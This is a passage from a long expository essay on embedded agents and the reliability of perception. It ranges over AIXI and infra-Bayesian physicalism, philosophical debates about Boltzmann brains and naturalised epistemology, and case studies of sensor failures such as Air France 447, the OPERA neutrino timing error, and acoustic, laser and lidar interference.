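Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed *infra-Bayesian physicalism* to avoid this. A hypothesis in their theory describes the universe without reference to what the agent sees. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places in this universe where that code is running. If the hypothesis is true, the agent should expect to see whatever input the code receives there. The agent can more or less ignore a universe that doesn't contain it. In the towel case, "all pixels are black" is now a long description of one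 object in a large world, so the hypothesis about the constant of nature becomes very improbable.

"Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the theory handles ignorance. The agent works with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result across the set. Kosoy illustrates the benefit with an agent that observes one bit a day and understands only the even days. An ordinary Bayesian learner has to assign probabilities to the odd days too, and if these are wrong, it may fail to learn the pattern on the even days. Joint AIXI fails in a similar way, with actions in place of the odd days. An infra-Bayesian agent can learn the pattern on the even days without committing to probabilities for the odd ones.

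The theory turns the bridge into a question about computation, so it needs a criterion for when a physical process counts as running a given program. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, by a loose enough standard, even a rock runs every simple program. Kosoy and Appel use a mathematical criterion, and everything the agent infers about its surroundings depends on it. The agent also has to know its own code, which people do not.

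Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), had gone further and removed the agent's inputs altogether. They first let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code and memory while a separate machine still runs the code. They then dropped the separate machine, so that the environment itself computes the agent. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step t. The value of its history so far is

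$$V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1\ldots\pi_{t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t) + V(\pi_1\ldots\pi_t)\bigr]$$

Here ρ gives the probability that the environment turns the agent's part of the world into πₜ, u measures how good the result is, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those below some maximum length. The formula contains no actions or observations. Perceiving, learning and being damaged are all changes that the environment makes to the same memory.

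One example is an agent in the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells and does well for as long as a certain pattern inside it, its "heart", survives. Moving patterns called gliders may hit and destroy the heart, so a good starting square might have to detect and avoid them. Once the square begins to interact with neighbouring cells, the heart can drift out of the original square, and the boundary between agent and environment may become unclear or disappear.

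This describes an embedded agent's situation faithfully, but it doesn't explain how the agent should interpret anything. The probabilities ρ are those of whoever designs the starting program. If that program learns about gliders, it does so by some method that the formula doesn't describe. "Formalizing Embeddedness Failures" similarly argues that the model seems to capture every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

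Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, keep more of AIXI's structure. Their agents form beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and they predict their own actions along with their percepts. An agent's action can therefore be evidence about the outside world. Suppose two robots run copies of the same program in similar rooms. If one finds itself turning left, it has reason to expect that the other will too, even if it can't see it. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for short programs leads agents to expect this, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

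The predictions of Meulemans and colleagues' agents converge to the truth if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses. AIXI can't meet this condition in a world that contains AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable and AIXI itself is not. Meulemans and colleagues give their agents and universes access to a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It sometimes answers at random to avoid contradictions. With this oracle, agents and their hypotheses are equally powerful. The theory shows that an agent can consistently include itself in its model of the world. It assumes ideal agents with unlimited time to compute, so it doesn't show that a real machine could do the calculation.

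*The World Is Bigger!* proposes judging an agent smaller than its world by its ability to keep learning new predictions and to adapt its behaviour to them, rather than by whether it arrives at a final, correct model. This standard suits an observer that must discard old records to make room for new ones.

### Where the readings begin

This leaves open which part of the world is the agent. Demski and Garrabrant pointed out that an embedded agent has no well-defined input channel, and Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that the agent has no natural boundary either. They repeat the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of what she perceives with or something she perceives, depending on what she is doing. Similarly, someone could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network or around only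 the last few layers, which would make the earlier layers part of the environment. Some standard quantities change with this choice, including which policy is best.

Moving a perceiver's boundary changes what counts as a reading. A robot's readings begin with light if its camera counts as part of the robot, and with the camera's electrical signal if it doesn't. In the second case, the lens is one more outside object that the robot may be wrong about. Abel and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds, without a formal proof, that the choice of boundary is arbitrary. That seems too strong for practical purposes such as repair, where it makes sense to put the boundary at the last part that one has good reason to trust. But their argument doesn't make facts about the world arbitrary, because the same light passes through the same lens wherever someone puts the boundary.

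### Could AIXI learn that it has a body?

Defenders of AIXI doubt that it needs such extensive changes. *responses to all criticisms of aixi*, an essay in a series that proposes AIXI as a basis for research on agents, concedes that AIXI is a Cartesian dualist and that this is philosophically troubling. It replies that people were dualists for thousands of years, survived, and eventually discovered neuroscience. Evolution seems to have dealt with the danger of dualism by simple means such as pain, and a small modification might do the same for AIXI.

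The defence is that a robot running a close approximation of AIXI can learn to protect its computer without ever believing that its choices happen there. The robot can watch its arm through its camera. As long as the arm moves as the robot chose, those choices are the simplest explanation of the movement. If an engineer then harmlessly interferes with the computer and the arm does something else, the robot can learn that events inside the computer affect whether the arm moves as chosen. Once it also knows some physics, it can infer that a heavy falling weight would interfere permanently, so it will avoid dropping an anvil on the computer.

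Some versions of the AIXI theory can represent something like death. The formula for AIXI's plans leaves out any program that stops supplying percepts, but these versions keep such programs and treat their weight as the chance that the percepts will end.

In the discussion of *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014), a commenter argued that a traditional agent can treat its own destruction as a state of the world in which it can never gain reward again. Bensinger agreed, but replied that an agent needs to know anything useful about the physical conditions of its own computing, not just what would kill it. He doubted that a series of patches would cover all of that. The commenter answered that a smart enough agent will learn a model of itself if it needs one to explain what it observes, as long as it can learn safely. *The Problem with AIXI* argues that AIXI's fault would remain in a version that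 real computers could run, because such a machine would be a physical object and its environment would change it in ways that its percepts do not show.

Each side is right about different cases. If damage shows up in later percepts and comes in mild forms first, AIXI can learn about it like any other regularity. The engineer in the example provided that kind of lesson. But if heat slowly alters how the robot computes its predictions, the robot will use the altered computation to compare its arm with its choices, and it may notice nothing. It would have a reason to check the temperature if it had a hypothesis on which its reasoning is a process in that box. AIXI has no such hypothesis, so no amount of data can make one probable. The comparison with people helps the defence less than it seems to, because a person can come to believe that she thinks with her brain.

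### Building new sensors

These learners work with the data their sensors deliver, so none can recover a distinction that the sensors missed. A machine that measures only size and colour can't tell real apples from wax ones of the same size and colour. The machine's designer, as Cariani (1998) points out, has to notice the problem and add another measurement, perhaps weight. A good new measurement can also make a hard but solvable problem easy.

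Cariani describes several ways an agent could do this for itself. It can put a device between the world and a sensor it already has. People can't sense radioactivity, but a Geiger counter turns it into clicks that they can hear with unchanged ears. An agent can also act on an object and observe what happens, as a child does when it pokes something to see if it moves. The child might never have learned this just by watching.

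The most radical way is to grow a new sensor. The immune system constantly produces new antibodies, molecules that bind to particular shapes, and makes more of those that bind to an invader. In the 1950s the British cybernetician Gordon Pask built an electrochemical device that could also grow a sensor. Electric currents from platinum electrodes made metal threads grow in a liquid. Vibrations from outside shook the liquid, and by rewarding useful growth Pask could get the threads to respond to sound, although no part of the device was designed for hearing.

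Cariani says that a device that can choose its own sensors gains some *epistemic autonomy* from its designer, who no longer has to foresee every distinction it will need. The device still depends on some process for judging which new sensors are useful. Pask made that judgment himself for his device.

A cart with only a speed sensor has very little to work out about what its readings mean. No program can work out the cart's position from its speed readings alone. Adding a switch beside the track that closes once as the cart rolls past makes this possible, because it raises the rank of the observability matrix from 1 to 2.

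## Whether physics undermines the evidence for physics

People interpret their readings with the help of physics, but the evidence for physics consists of readings. Bertrand Russell thought that this left science "at war with itself". According to physics, as Russell (1940), in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth*, pointed out, seeing a stone is the last event in a long causal chain that starts at the stone. Someone who thinks she is observing a stone is really observing its effects on her. Russell argued as follows:

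1. Naive realism, the doctrine that things are what they seem, leads to physics.
2. Physics, if true, shows that naive realism is false.
3. So naive realism, if true, is false.
4. So naive realism is false.

The last step is valid, because a claim that implies its own falsehood can't be true, but there is a problem with the first. Keller and Westphal (2015), in *What Does Russell's Argument Against Naive Realism Prove?*, agree with Hiram McLendon's 1956 objection that naive realism led to physics only historically. Physicists began by trusting their senses and ended with a theory that contradicted them. The argument works only if naive realism implies physics, and naive realism doesn't, because in a world without atoms grass could still be green exactly as it looks.

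Russell didn't need the first premise, since anyone who accepts physics can conclude from the second alone that naive realism is false. But Westphal thinks the argument can then be turned against physics. Charles's law says that a gas expands when heated at constant pressure, and physicists have no reason to believe it unless their observations of gases were true. If physics requires things to be as they seem and also implies that they aren't, physics is false. Westphal accepts this conclusion, while Keller thinks that physics and naive realism are compatible.

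The premise that physics requires naive realism seems too strong. To support Charles's law, an observer must be able to tell a larger volume from a smaller one and a hotter gas from a cooler one. What she sees and feels has to vary with the gas, but heat in the gas needn't resemble her feeling of warmth. Russell's argument therefore doesn't refute the view that perception carries information about things, which is all that physics needs from perception.

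### Whether evolution favours accurate perception

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist, argues that natural selection has shaped perception to be useful, which generally makes it inaccurate. He compares what people see to the icons on a computer screen, which help the user by hiding the circuits. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) presents a theorem that a strategy aiming only at the best expected payoff does better than one that first estimates the true state of the world. Hoffman also ran thousands of computer simulations, described in Scientific American, in which organisms tuned only to truth lost to organisms tuned only to fitness.

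An invented example shows how much the payoffs matter. Each pond has one of four equally common salt levels, and an animal's senses can send only two different signals.

| What the signal distinguishes | Animal thrives at levels 2 and 3 | Animal thrives at levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Less salt (1, 2) from more salt (3, 4) | Useless | Perfect |
| Middling (2, 3) from extreme (1, 4) | Perfect | Useless |

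If the animal always needs a middling amount of salt, the second kind of perception wins, as in Hoffman's simulations. If its needs change after a hot day, the first kind may win. Angelucci et al., in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, criticize the simulations for assuming that the environment stays the same. In their model of a changing environment, an organism that detects apparently useless information does better, up to a point, even when it uses no more bits than its rival. Rational Realm's *Donald Hoffman's Conscious Realism* adds that the simulations fit only a very simple organism with a single source of information.

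Both kinds of signal in the table carry exactly one bit of information about salt. An animal with the second kind can't rank ponds by saltiness, but it learns something true about them. Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019) records the philosopher Jonathan Cohen's objection that Hoffman in effect argues for accurate perception of payoffs. Hoffman and his colleagues published a reply in 2015.

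Hoffman's argument also resembles Russell's, because it uses evolution to question perception, and people learned about evolution by looking at fossils and animals. He can say the theorem shows that the usual assumptions about perception and evolution conflict. But then he needs a further reason to give up the assumption about perception rather than one about how payoffs work. The simulations support a weaker conclusion, that senses shaped by evolution may sort the world in ways that suit the animal.

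### Observers that form by chance

Cosmology raises a harder problem, which concerns memory as well as perception. In the 1890s the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that the universe might be in thermal equilibrium, and that the orderly region people see might be a rare chance fluctuation. *Entropy* measures how many arrangements of a system's particles would look the same on a large scale, so an orderly state has low entropy. A chance fall in entropy of ΔS has a probability proportional to e^(−ΔS), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1. Small fluctuations are therefore far more common than large ones.

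This makes it unlikely that the history we infer from our records happened. As *The Thermodynamic Arrow* explains, entropy was lower in the sixteenth century than it is now. Chance would therefore produce a twenty-first century containing "Shakespearian" texts far more often than a sixteenth century containing Shakespeare. The smallest fluctuation that could contain an observer might be a single brain with false memories, which physicists call a *Boltzmann brain*.

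*Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (Carroll, 2017) compares the number of Boltzmann brains with the number of ordinary observers in a universe that lasts an extremely long time.

1. He puts the number of ordinary observers, who evolved after the Big Bang, at no more than about 10¹²⁴.
2. A brain forms by chance at a rate of roughly e^(−10⁶⁶). The number is so small that it hardly matters whether the rate is per second or per year.
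3. If the universe lasts for about e^(10¹²²) seconds, the expected number of Boltzmann brains is about e^(10¹²² − 10⁶⁶), which is still roughly e^(10¹²²).

The standard model of cosmology, ΛCDM, arguably describes such a universe. If the energy of empty space stays constant, space keeps a tiny temperature forever, and thermal fluctuations may continue without end. Carroll thinks this isn't certain, because empty space might decay first or settle into a quantum state in which nothing fluctuates.

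Suppose that the universe does contain all these brains. Only a small fraction have exactly the memories that a particular reader has now, but they still vastly outnumber the one ordinary person who has them. The reader can't rule out being one of these brains by checking her evidence again. She might look again at the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang and find it still there, but most observers who remember having just checked would also be fluctuations. Unlike Russell's hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, which had no evidence in its favour, the hypothesis that she is a fluctuation seems to follow from a well-tested theory.

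### Carroll's reply and the objections to it

Carroll replies that a theory of this kind is *cognitively unstable*, because nobody can both believe it and have good reasons to. If the reader is a Boltzmann brain, her knowledge of cosmology and her reasons for thinking that Boltzmann brains exist both arose by chance. He recommends giving any such theory a *prior* (its probability before any evidence) of zero or nearly zero, though he doesn't claim that the instability proves it false. As *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes, such a prior would let cosmologists rule out models that fit all their observations.

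Maggiani sets out two objections to the rule in *Effective Realism and the Problem of Boltzmann Brains*. The first, from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, is that a theory can undermine its own evidence and still be fairly plausible. For example, somebody might control all the information an agent receives, including everything it hears about the controller. The agent could never get trustworthy evidence of this, but in some circumstances it would be wrong to dismiss the possibility.

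The second objection, from Adam Elga, is that the rule would give people absurd powers. Suppose engineers build a machine that will create huge numbers of deceived observers if a nuclear war begins. The rule gives almost no probability to a future in which deceived observers outnumber the rest. People could therefore be confident that there will be no nuclear war just because they built the machine.

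Elga (2025), in *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability*, also argues that the instability is an illusion. In his example, someone swallows a pill from a bottle and then reads the label, which says that the pill is Labelscramble, a drug that makes people hallucinate random drug descriptions on labels. If she trusts her eyes, she should conclude that she took the drug and can't trust them. But if she did take it, she seems to have no reason to think she did.

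She can resolve the puzzle and reach a stable conclusion by asking how likely each hypothesis made what she saw. If she was certain beforehand that only Labelscramble could make her see those words, seeing them proves that she took it, whether or not her eyes work. But the drug might instead make her see random strings of a hundred characters, which are nearly always gibberish, while bottles are sometimes mislabeled. In that case, seeing a readable description of Labelscramble is strong evidence that the bottle is mislabeled and that she did not take the drug.

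A Boltzmann brain's experiences could be anything, so most would resemble gibberish. An ordinary person is far more likely than a Boltzmann brain to have coherent memories of learning cosmology. According to Maggiani, Elga ends up favouring the hypothesis that the universe contains no Boltzmann brains, although by ordinary standards the evidence suggests that it does. *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (Page, 2017) likewise argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning is enough to reject theories dominated by Boltzmann brains, without Carroll's extra rule.

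Elga acknowledges that his model relies on a disputed assumption, that an observer should reason as if she had been picked at random from among all observers. Carroll shows why philosophers disagree about it with an example from the physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Jupiter's atmosphere contains a trillion intelligent beings. If humans reason as if they had been picked at random from the solar system's inhabitants, they will conclude from being human that the chance is below 1%, without looking at Jupiter.

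Maggiani's own proposal, which assumes less, is to treat ΛCDM as an *effective theory*, one that physicists should believe only within the range where it works. Engineers do the same when they treat a steel bar as continuous, although that description fails at the scale of atoms. The evidence for ΛCDM covers less than 14 billion years, while Boltzmann brains become a problem only after more than 10^(10⁶⁶) years, so extending the model that far is a guess. Maggiani's proposal seems the most reasonable response to present cosmology, though it wouldn't help if physicists had strong evidence for a complete theory that still predicted the brains.

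### Memory and the second law

Rovelli and Wolpert (2024), in *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument*, find a different fault in the case for Boltzmann brains. The argument uses the laws of physics and present data. But a law relates events at different times, so present data give us reason to believe one only if we assume that some of the data faithfully record the past. Anyone who assumes this should conclude that she is not a Boltzmann brain.

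They compare the argument for Boltzmann brains to a murder trial. One video and some fingerprints point to Bob, but a second video shows a robber taking Bob's gun and firing it. A prosecutor can make Bob look guilty by hiding the second video. The argument similarly keeps the laws of physics but discards the records that support them.

A line of footprints is evidence that someone crossed a beach only because sand left alone gets smoother over time and doesn't form footprints by itself. All known memories that reliably record the past seem to depend in this way on the second law of thermodynamics, according to which entropy increases. Yet people believe the second law because of their records of past experiments.

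Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann brains, the time-asymmetry of memory, and the second law*, analyse this circle mathematically. They model the universe's entropy as a random process that follows the same rule forwards and backwards in time. A simple example is a set of 100 coins in which somebody turns over one at random every second. After a long time, about half show heads.

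Suppose this has gone on for a long time and 80 coins now show heads. A second from now, there will be 79 heads with 80% probability and 81 with 20% probability. Because the process has no direction in time, the same probabilities hold for a second ago, so the 80 heads are probably a chance peak. But if someone laid out all the coins heads up 26 seconds ago, there were probably 81 heads a second ago, and the number has been falling since the start.

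The rule for turning coins is the same in both cases. The conclusions differ because the observer takes different facts as known, and the rule doesn't determine which facts she should start from. A large number of heads corresponds to low entropy in the universe. Starting only from the universe's present entropy leads to the Boltzmann brain hypothesis, while starting only from low entropy at the Big Bang, an assumption called the *past hypothesis*, leads to the second law. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that the two starting points are equally legitimate in this formal respect.

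They also argue that an observer should use all the data she trusts. If she trusts both her estimate of today's entropy and the astronomical evidence of a low-entropy Big Bang, she has to start from both moments. Doing so contradicts the Boltzmann brain hypothesis and, for some entropy values, implies that the second law failed in the very recent past. In either case, she is still assuming that her data can be trusted.

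They argue that cognitive instability shows only that one argument for Boltzmann brains relies on inconsistent assumptions, not that the hypothesis is false. They also give a variant without the instability, in which the universe's entropy reached its minimum by chance in the year 1000 and has risen ever since. All the experiments behind modern physics would have taken place as recorded, so we would still have reason to believe the physics, but Roman ruins and dinosaur bones would be products of chance.

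Wolpert and colleagues show that a perceiver can't infer the past from present records without an assumption about the past, and that no data can supply that assumption. They don't argue for or against Boltzmann brains. Philosophers who respond to the general problem differ mainly in their views of such assumptions.

### Using science to explain science

The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought it hopeless to look outside science for its foundation. In "Epistemology Naturalized" (1969) he proposed studying how people get from a "meager input", such as patterns of light on the eye, to a "torrential output", their whole theory of the world. He wanted to understand science using its own resources, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* explains. *Traditional Epistemology and Epistemology Naturalized* describes this as a new direction for traditional epistemology,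 although many philosophers thought he was abandoning it.

Quine could accept the circle because he thought that doubts about the senses come from science. People call a bent-looking stick in water an illusion because they know what straight sticks are like. A scientist answering such a doubt may therefore use everything else she knows.

The Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud replied that this works only when we study other people. A psychologist can study a subject who believes there is a cup on the table, because she can look at the table herself and compare. If she regards all her own beliefs as constructions from meager input too, she has nothing to compare them with, and her explanation of how she came to believe in tables would also be a construction.

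Quine answered that a doubt is an ordinary scientific question if it makes a difference to some prediction, and is otherwise no concern of science. This doesn't explain how all of a person's beliefs about the world could be knowledge at once, which is what Stroud asked for. But it does allow an embedded perceiver to assert the findings of her best science, including those about her own eyes, as long as she is prepared to revise them.

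### Knowledge from a reliable process

*Reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, is the view that whether a belief counts as knowledge depends on how it arose. If a process usually produces true beliefs, a person can know things through it without having shown that it is reliable. A child can know that the bath is hot without knowing how nerves work. On this view, the circularity is harmless, because people with working eyes and memories could learn physics first and find out later why their eyes and memories work.

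The philosopher Jonathan Vogel showed that reliabilism makes some knowledge too easy to get. A driver trusts her fuel gauge, which is reliable, though she has never checked it. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. According to reliabilism, she knows that the tank is full. She can also see what the gauge reads, so she knows that it was right this time. After doing this a hundred times, she infers that the gauge is reliable. But she hasn't tested it, because she would have reached the same conclusion if it were broken.

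Reliabilists can reply that a test that could not have failed isn't a reliable way to learn about gauges. That seems right, but then the driver needs another way to check hers. Under reliabilism, a perceiver can know a great deal about her surroundings if her senses are reliable, but she can't use the theory to find out whether they are. Reliabilism also gives limited protection against chance fluctuations. Maggiani points out that whole galaxies could form by chance. Their inhabitants might perceive their surroundings reliably and still be wrong about the distant past.

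### Coherence and the boat

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their beliefs to sailors rebuilding their ship on the open sea. The sailors can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can't take the whole ship apart in a dry dock. On this view, a belief is supported by how well it fits with other beliefs. The history of thermometers is a good example, since each improvement relied on earlier instruments.

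Rovelli and Wolpert take a similar position. They accept that people trust the second law because of their records and trust the records because of the second law. They think this circularity is harmless as long as the whole picture stays coherent and keeps making successful predictions. The Boltzmann brain hypothesis makes the picture incoherent.

But a false story can also be coherent. The hypothesis about the year 1000 is coherent, and it agrees with the ordinary account about every experiment of the last thousand years. It leaves the bones and ruins to chance, whereas geology and history explain them. That is a good reason to prefer the ordinary account, but it depends on explanation being a guide to truth, which coherence alone doesn't establish.

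Agreement between sources supports a belief only if each source provides some evidence by itself. Suppose a temperature has ten equally likely values. A thermometer is right half the time and otherwise shows one of the nine wrong values at random. One reading makes the value it shows 50% likely. If a second, independent thermometer shows the same value, the probability rises to 90%. But if both thermometers display values at random, the probability stays at 10% even when they agree. A perceiver who relies on coherence can therefore claim that her picture of the world is well supported only if she already trusts her senses and memory a little.

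### Knowing the structure of things

Russell wrote in 1940 that perceptions resemble their objects at best "in certain very abstract ways". *Structural realism* develops this thought into the view that people can know how things are related, but not what those things are like in themselves. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall defended a version of it with an example from optics. In the nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel used the theory that light is a vibration in an elastic ether to derive equations for reflected light. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations.

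The mathematician Max Newman had already found a serious difficulty in 1928, and Russell admitted that he was right. Suppose someone knows only that some relation puts three objects in order. This is true of any three objects, since one could list them alphabetically. In general, if we know only that some relation with a given structure exists among certain things, we know almost nothing about them except how many there are.

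A structural realist has to say which relations she means. If "A is warmer than B" means that heat flows from A to B when they touch, then an ordering of three cups by warmth could be false. But she is then claiming to know a particular physical relation, which is more than bare structure. This view suits a perceiver with physical sensors, because a thermometer responds to heat flow and doesn't show what heat might be like apart from its effects. The view doesn't help with false memories, since a perceiver can know how the cups compared yesterday only if she can trust a record of the comparison.

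## When the world or the agent alters the sensor

A sensor has to be exposed to the world to measure it, so the world can also block it, damage it or make it give false readings. The probe that measures an aircraft's speed, for instance, is a tube with an open front end, so ice can enter it along with the air.

### Ice in the airspeed probes

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The official French report, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), explains how the aircraft, an Airbus A330, measured its speed. One set of sensors measured the pressure of the surrounding air, and heated tubes called Pitot probes measured the higher pressure of the air that ran into them. The faster the aircraft flies, the more the two pressures differ. At Mach 0.8, or 80% of the speed of sound,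 the pressure in the probe is about 52% higher than outside, but at Mach 0.3 only about 6% higher.

In a dense cloud of ice crystals, a probe can take in more ice than its heater can melt. The pressure reading then falls towards that of the surrounding air, and the computers calculate too low a speed. The crystals bounce off the outside of the probe, so no ice builds up there. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two.

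BEA gives an example in which ice makes an aircraft flying at Mach 0.8 appear to fly at Mach 0.3:

| Quantity | True value | Calculated value |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed on the pilots' display | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 feet | about 34,700 feet |
| Outside temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

The calculated wind changes because the computer derives it from ground speed and airspeed. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration inside the aircraft, still correctly show a ground speed of 431 knots. The computed airspeed is now only 182 knots, so the computer attributes the remaining 249 knots to the wind. All four errors come from a single wrong pressure, so the values' consistency is no evidence that they are right.

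The A330 has three Pitot probes, which supply three separate speed calculations. Its flight control computers normally use the middle value. If one speed differs too much from the other two, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both. This works well when one probe fails. But if two probes iced up together and gave similar readings, the rule would reject the correct speed.

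On Flight 447, the airspeed readings became inconsistent at about 2:10 a.m. UTC, probably because of ice crystals, and the autopilot disconnected. The control computers switched to a mode with fewer protections. The copilots then destabilised the aircraft with their control inputs and did not apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift, but the crew did not recognise the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

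Lawyers still dispute how far the crew's mistakes excuse Air France and Airbus. In May 2026 a Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter, reversing a 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the presiding judge said that the lower court had ignored the chain of causes in which the pilots acted. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026) reports that both companies said they would appeal. An earlier AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

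### A badly connected cable

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy announced that neutrinos from CERN, 730 km away near Geneva, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Neutrinos are particles that pass easily through rock. The physicists had timed more than 15,000 of them, so chance could not explain the result.

OPERA's clock got its time from a GPS receiver on the surface, through an optical fibre 8.3 km long. The physicists had measured the signal's travel time through the fibre and allowed for it. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reports in its corrected version that the fibre was badly connected to the clock, so less light got through. In dimmer light, the receiving circuit's output rose more slowly, so it took longer to reach the level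 that set the clock. The clock therefore ran about 73 nanoseconds late, and every neutrino got a time stamp that was too early.

The physicists found the fault when they measured the fibre's delay again in December 2011. It had been 40,996 nanoseconds in 2006 but was now 41,069. By mid-February they had traced the difference to the connector, and when they reconnected the fibre properly, the delay fell to 40,994.

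This showed that the connection was bad in December, but not that it had been bad while the neutrinos were arriving. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, settled the question with another detector, LVD, about 160 m away in the same laboratory. Muons, particles produced by cosmic rays, sometimes travel horizontally through a thin part of the mountain and cross both detectors. The physicists found 306 such muons in data from about 1,200 days. The time difference between the two detectors shifted by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, in August 2008 and shifted back in December 2011. Every neutrino in OPERA's analysis arrived between those dates. This check of the clock did not rely on the distance to CERN or on any assumption about neutrinos.

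The second fault was an oscillator in OPERA's clock that ran fast by about one part in eight million, which made the time stamps up to 74 nanoseconds too late. Correcting only the cable would have made the neutrinos seem about 13 nanoseconds late. With both corrections they arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, well within the measurement's uncertainty, so their measured speed agreed with the speed of light.

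OPERA had repeated its measurement in November 2011 with much shorter pulses of neutrinos. The neutrinos still seemed to arrive early, and CERN said the test confirmed the accuracy of the timing. But as *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013) points out, the cable was still badly connected during this test. The test could rule out errors in the timing of the pulses at CERN, but not errors in OPERA's clock.

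In March 2012 physicists at ICARUS, a nearby experiment with independent timing, reported that seven neutrinos had travelled at the speed of light. Those seven were a better check for this error than OPERA's 15,000, because the cable delay affected every OPERA reading and averaging could not remove it.

### Why a spare sensor may not help

Engineers often protect against failures by installing more than one sensor. Suppose, as an illustration, that each of two sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same flight only once in a million flights. But a single event, such as flying into ice, may disable both. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. If p is the chance that one sensor fails and β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that both fail is

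βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 1/1,000 and β = 1/10, this is about 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times what it would be if the sensors failed independently. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. A third identical sensor would reduce the chance of losing every sensor by less than 1%, because the common cause would disable it too. Reducing β to 1/100 helps far more, since both sensors would then fail on only about 1 in 91,000 flights.

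The best way to reduce β is usually to add a sensor that works on a different physical principle. Ice in a Pitot probe has no effect on an inertial sensor. But such a sensor often measures a different quantity, so the agent needs a model to compare the two. An aircraft's inertial sensors give its speed over the ground, which differs from its airspeed because of the wind. Someone who expects a 30-knot headwind can tell that something is wrong when the computer calculates a 249-knot tailwind. But she can't calculate the exact airspeed from the ground speed unless she knows the exact wind.

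### Interference by sound and light

Many sensors also respond to things they were not built to measure, and somebody can exploit this deliberately. Phones, drones and headsets sense motion with a tiny mass on a silicon chip, which sound can shake. *Siren Song* (2025) investigated this in extended-reality headsets, which have to track their wearers' movements. It describes the measured acceleration as

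ŝ(t) = s(t) + A₀ sₐ(t),

where s is the true acceleration, sₐ is the effect of the sound and A₀ is the fraction that reaches the device. As with the unknown error in the cart's position sensor, the agent can't separate the two terms from their sum alone.

A sound pushes the mass back and forth equally, but its effect may not average out, because the circuit samples the motion only at certain moments. If the vibration repeats in step with the samples, each one falls at the same point in the cycle, and the motion looks like a steady acceleration. (For the same reason, a turning wheel can appear to stand still in a film.) An overloaded amplifier can have a similar effect if it cuts off the vibration more on one side than on the other.

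Microphones can respond to light. In 2019 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues showed that a laser beam of varying brightness could make a microphone produce a signal like that of speech. Some voice-controlled devices carried out these silent commands from up to 110 m away. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensors' responses to unintended signals, warns more generally about sensors with exposed membranes, such as microphones and barometers. It also finds that attacks with sound or radio waves usually have a short range and need bulky, expensive equipment. But many attackers used more powerful equipment than necessary, so this requirement may not remain much of an obstacle.

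Self-driving cars and robots often use *lidar*, which measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses it sends out. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 cm, and an error as large as the one at OPERA would change it by 11 m. A lidar can't easily distinguish reflections of its own pulses from another laser's pulses of the same wavelength. If enough stray pulses reach it, it may report objects at random distances and lose the real ones among them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) says that modern lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them recognisable patterns, mainly to avoid interference from other lidars. In earlier tests, these measures did not prevent serious failures such as failing to detect pedestrians.

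The consequences depend on how the car combines its sensors. Another survey called *SoK* (2025), on autonomous vehicles, traces how sensor errors affect driving. If the software relies mainly on lidar, a missing reflection can cause the car to fail to detect an object, plan badly and collide. For this to happen, the interference generally has to last and affect objects close to the car. A different lidar error can make the car miscalculate its own movement and drift or leave the road.

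### How well the defences work

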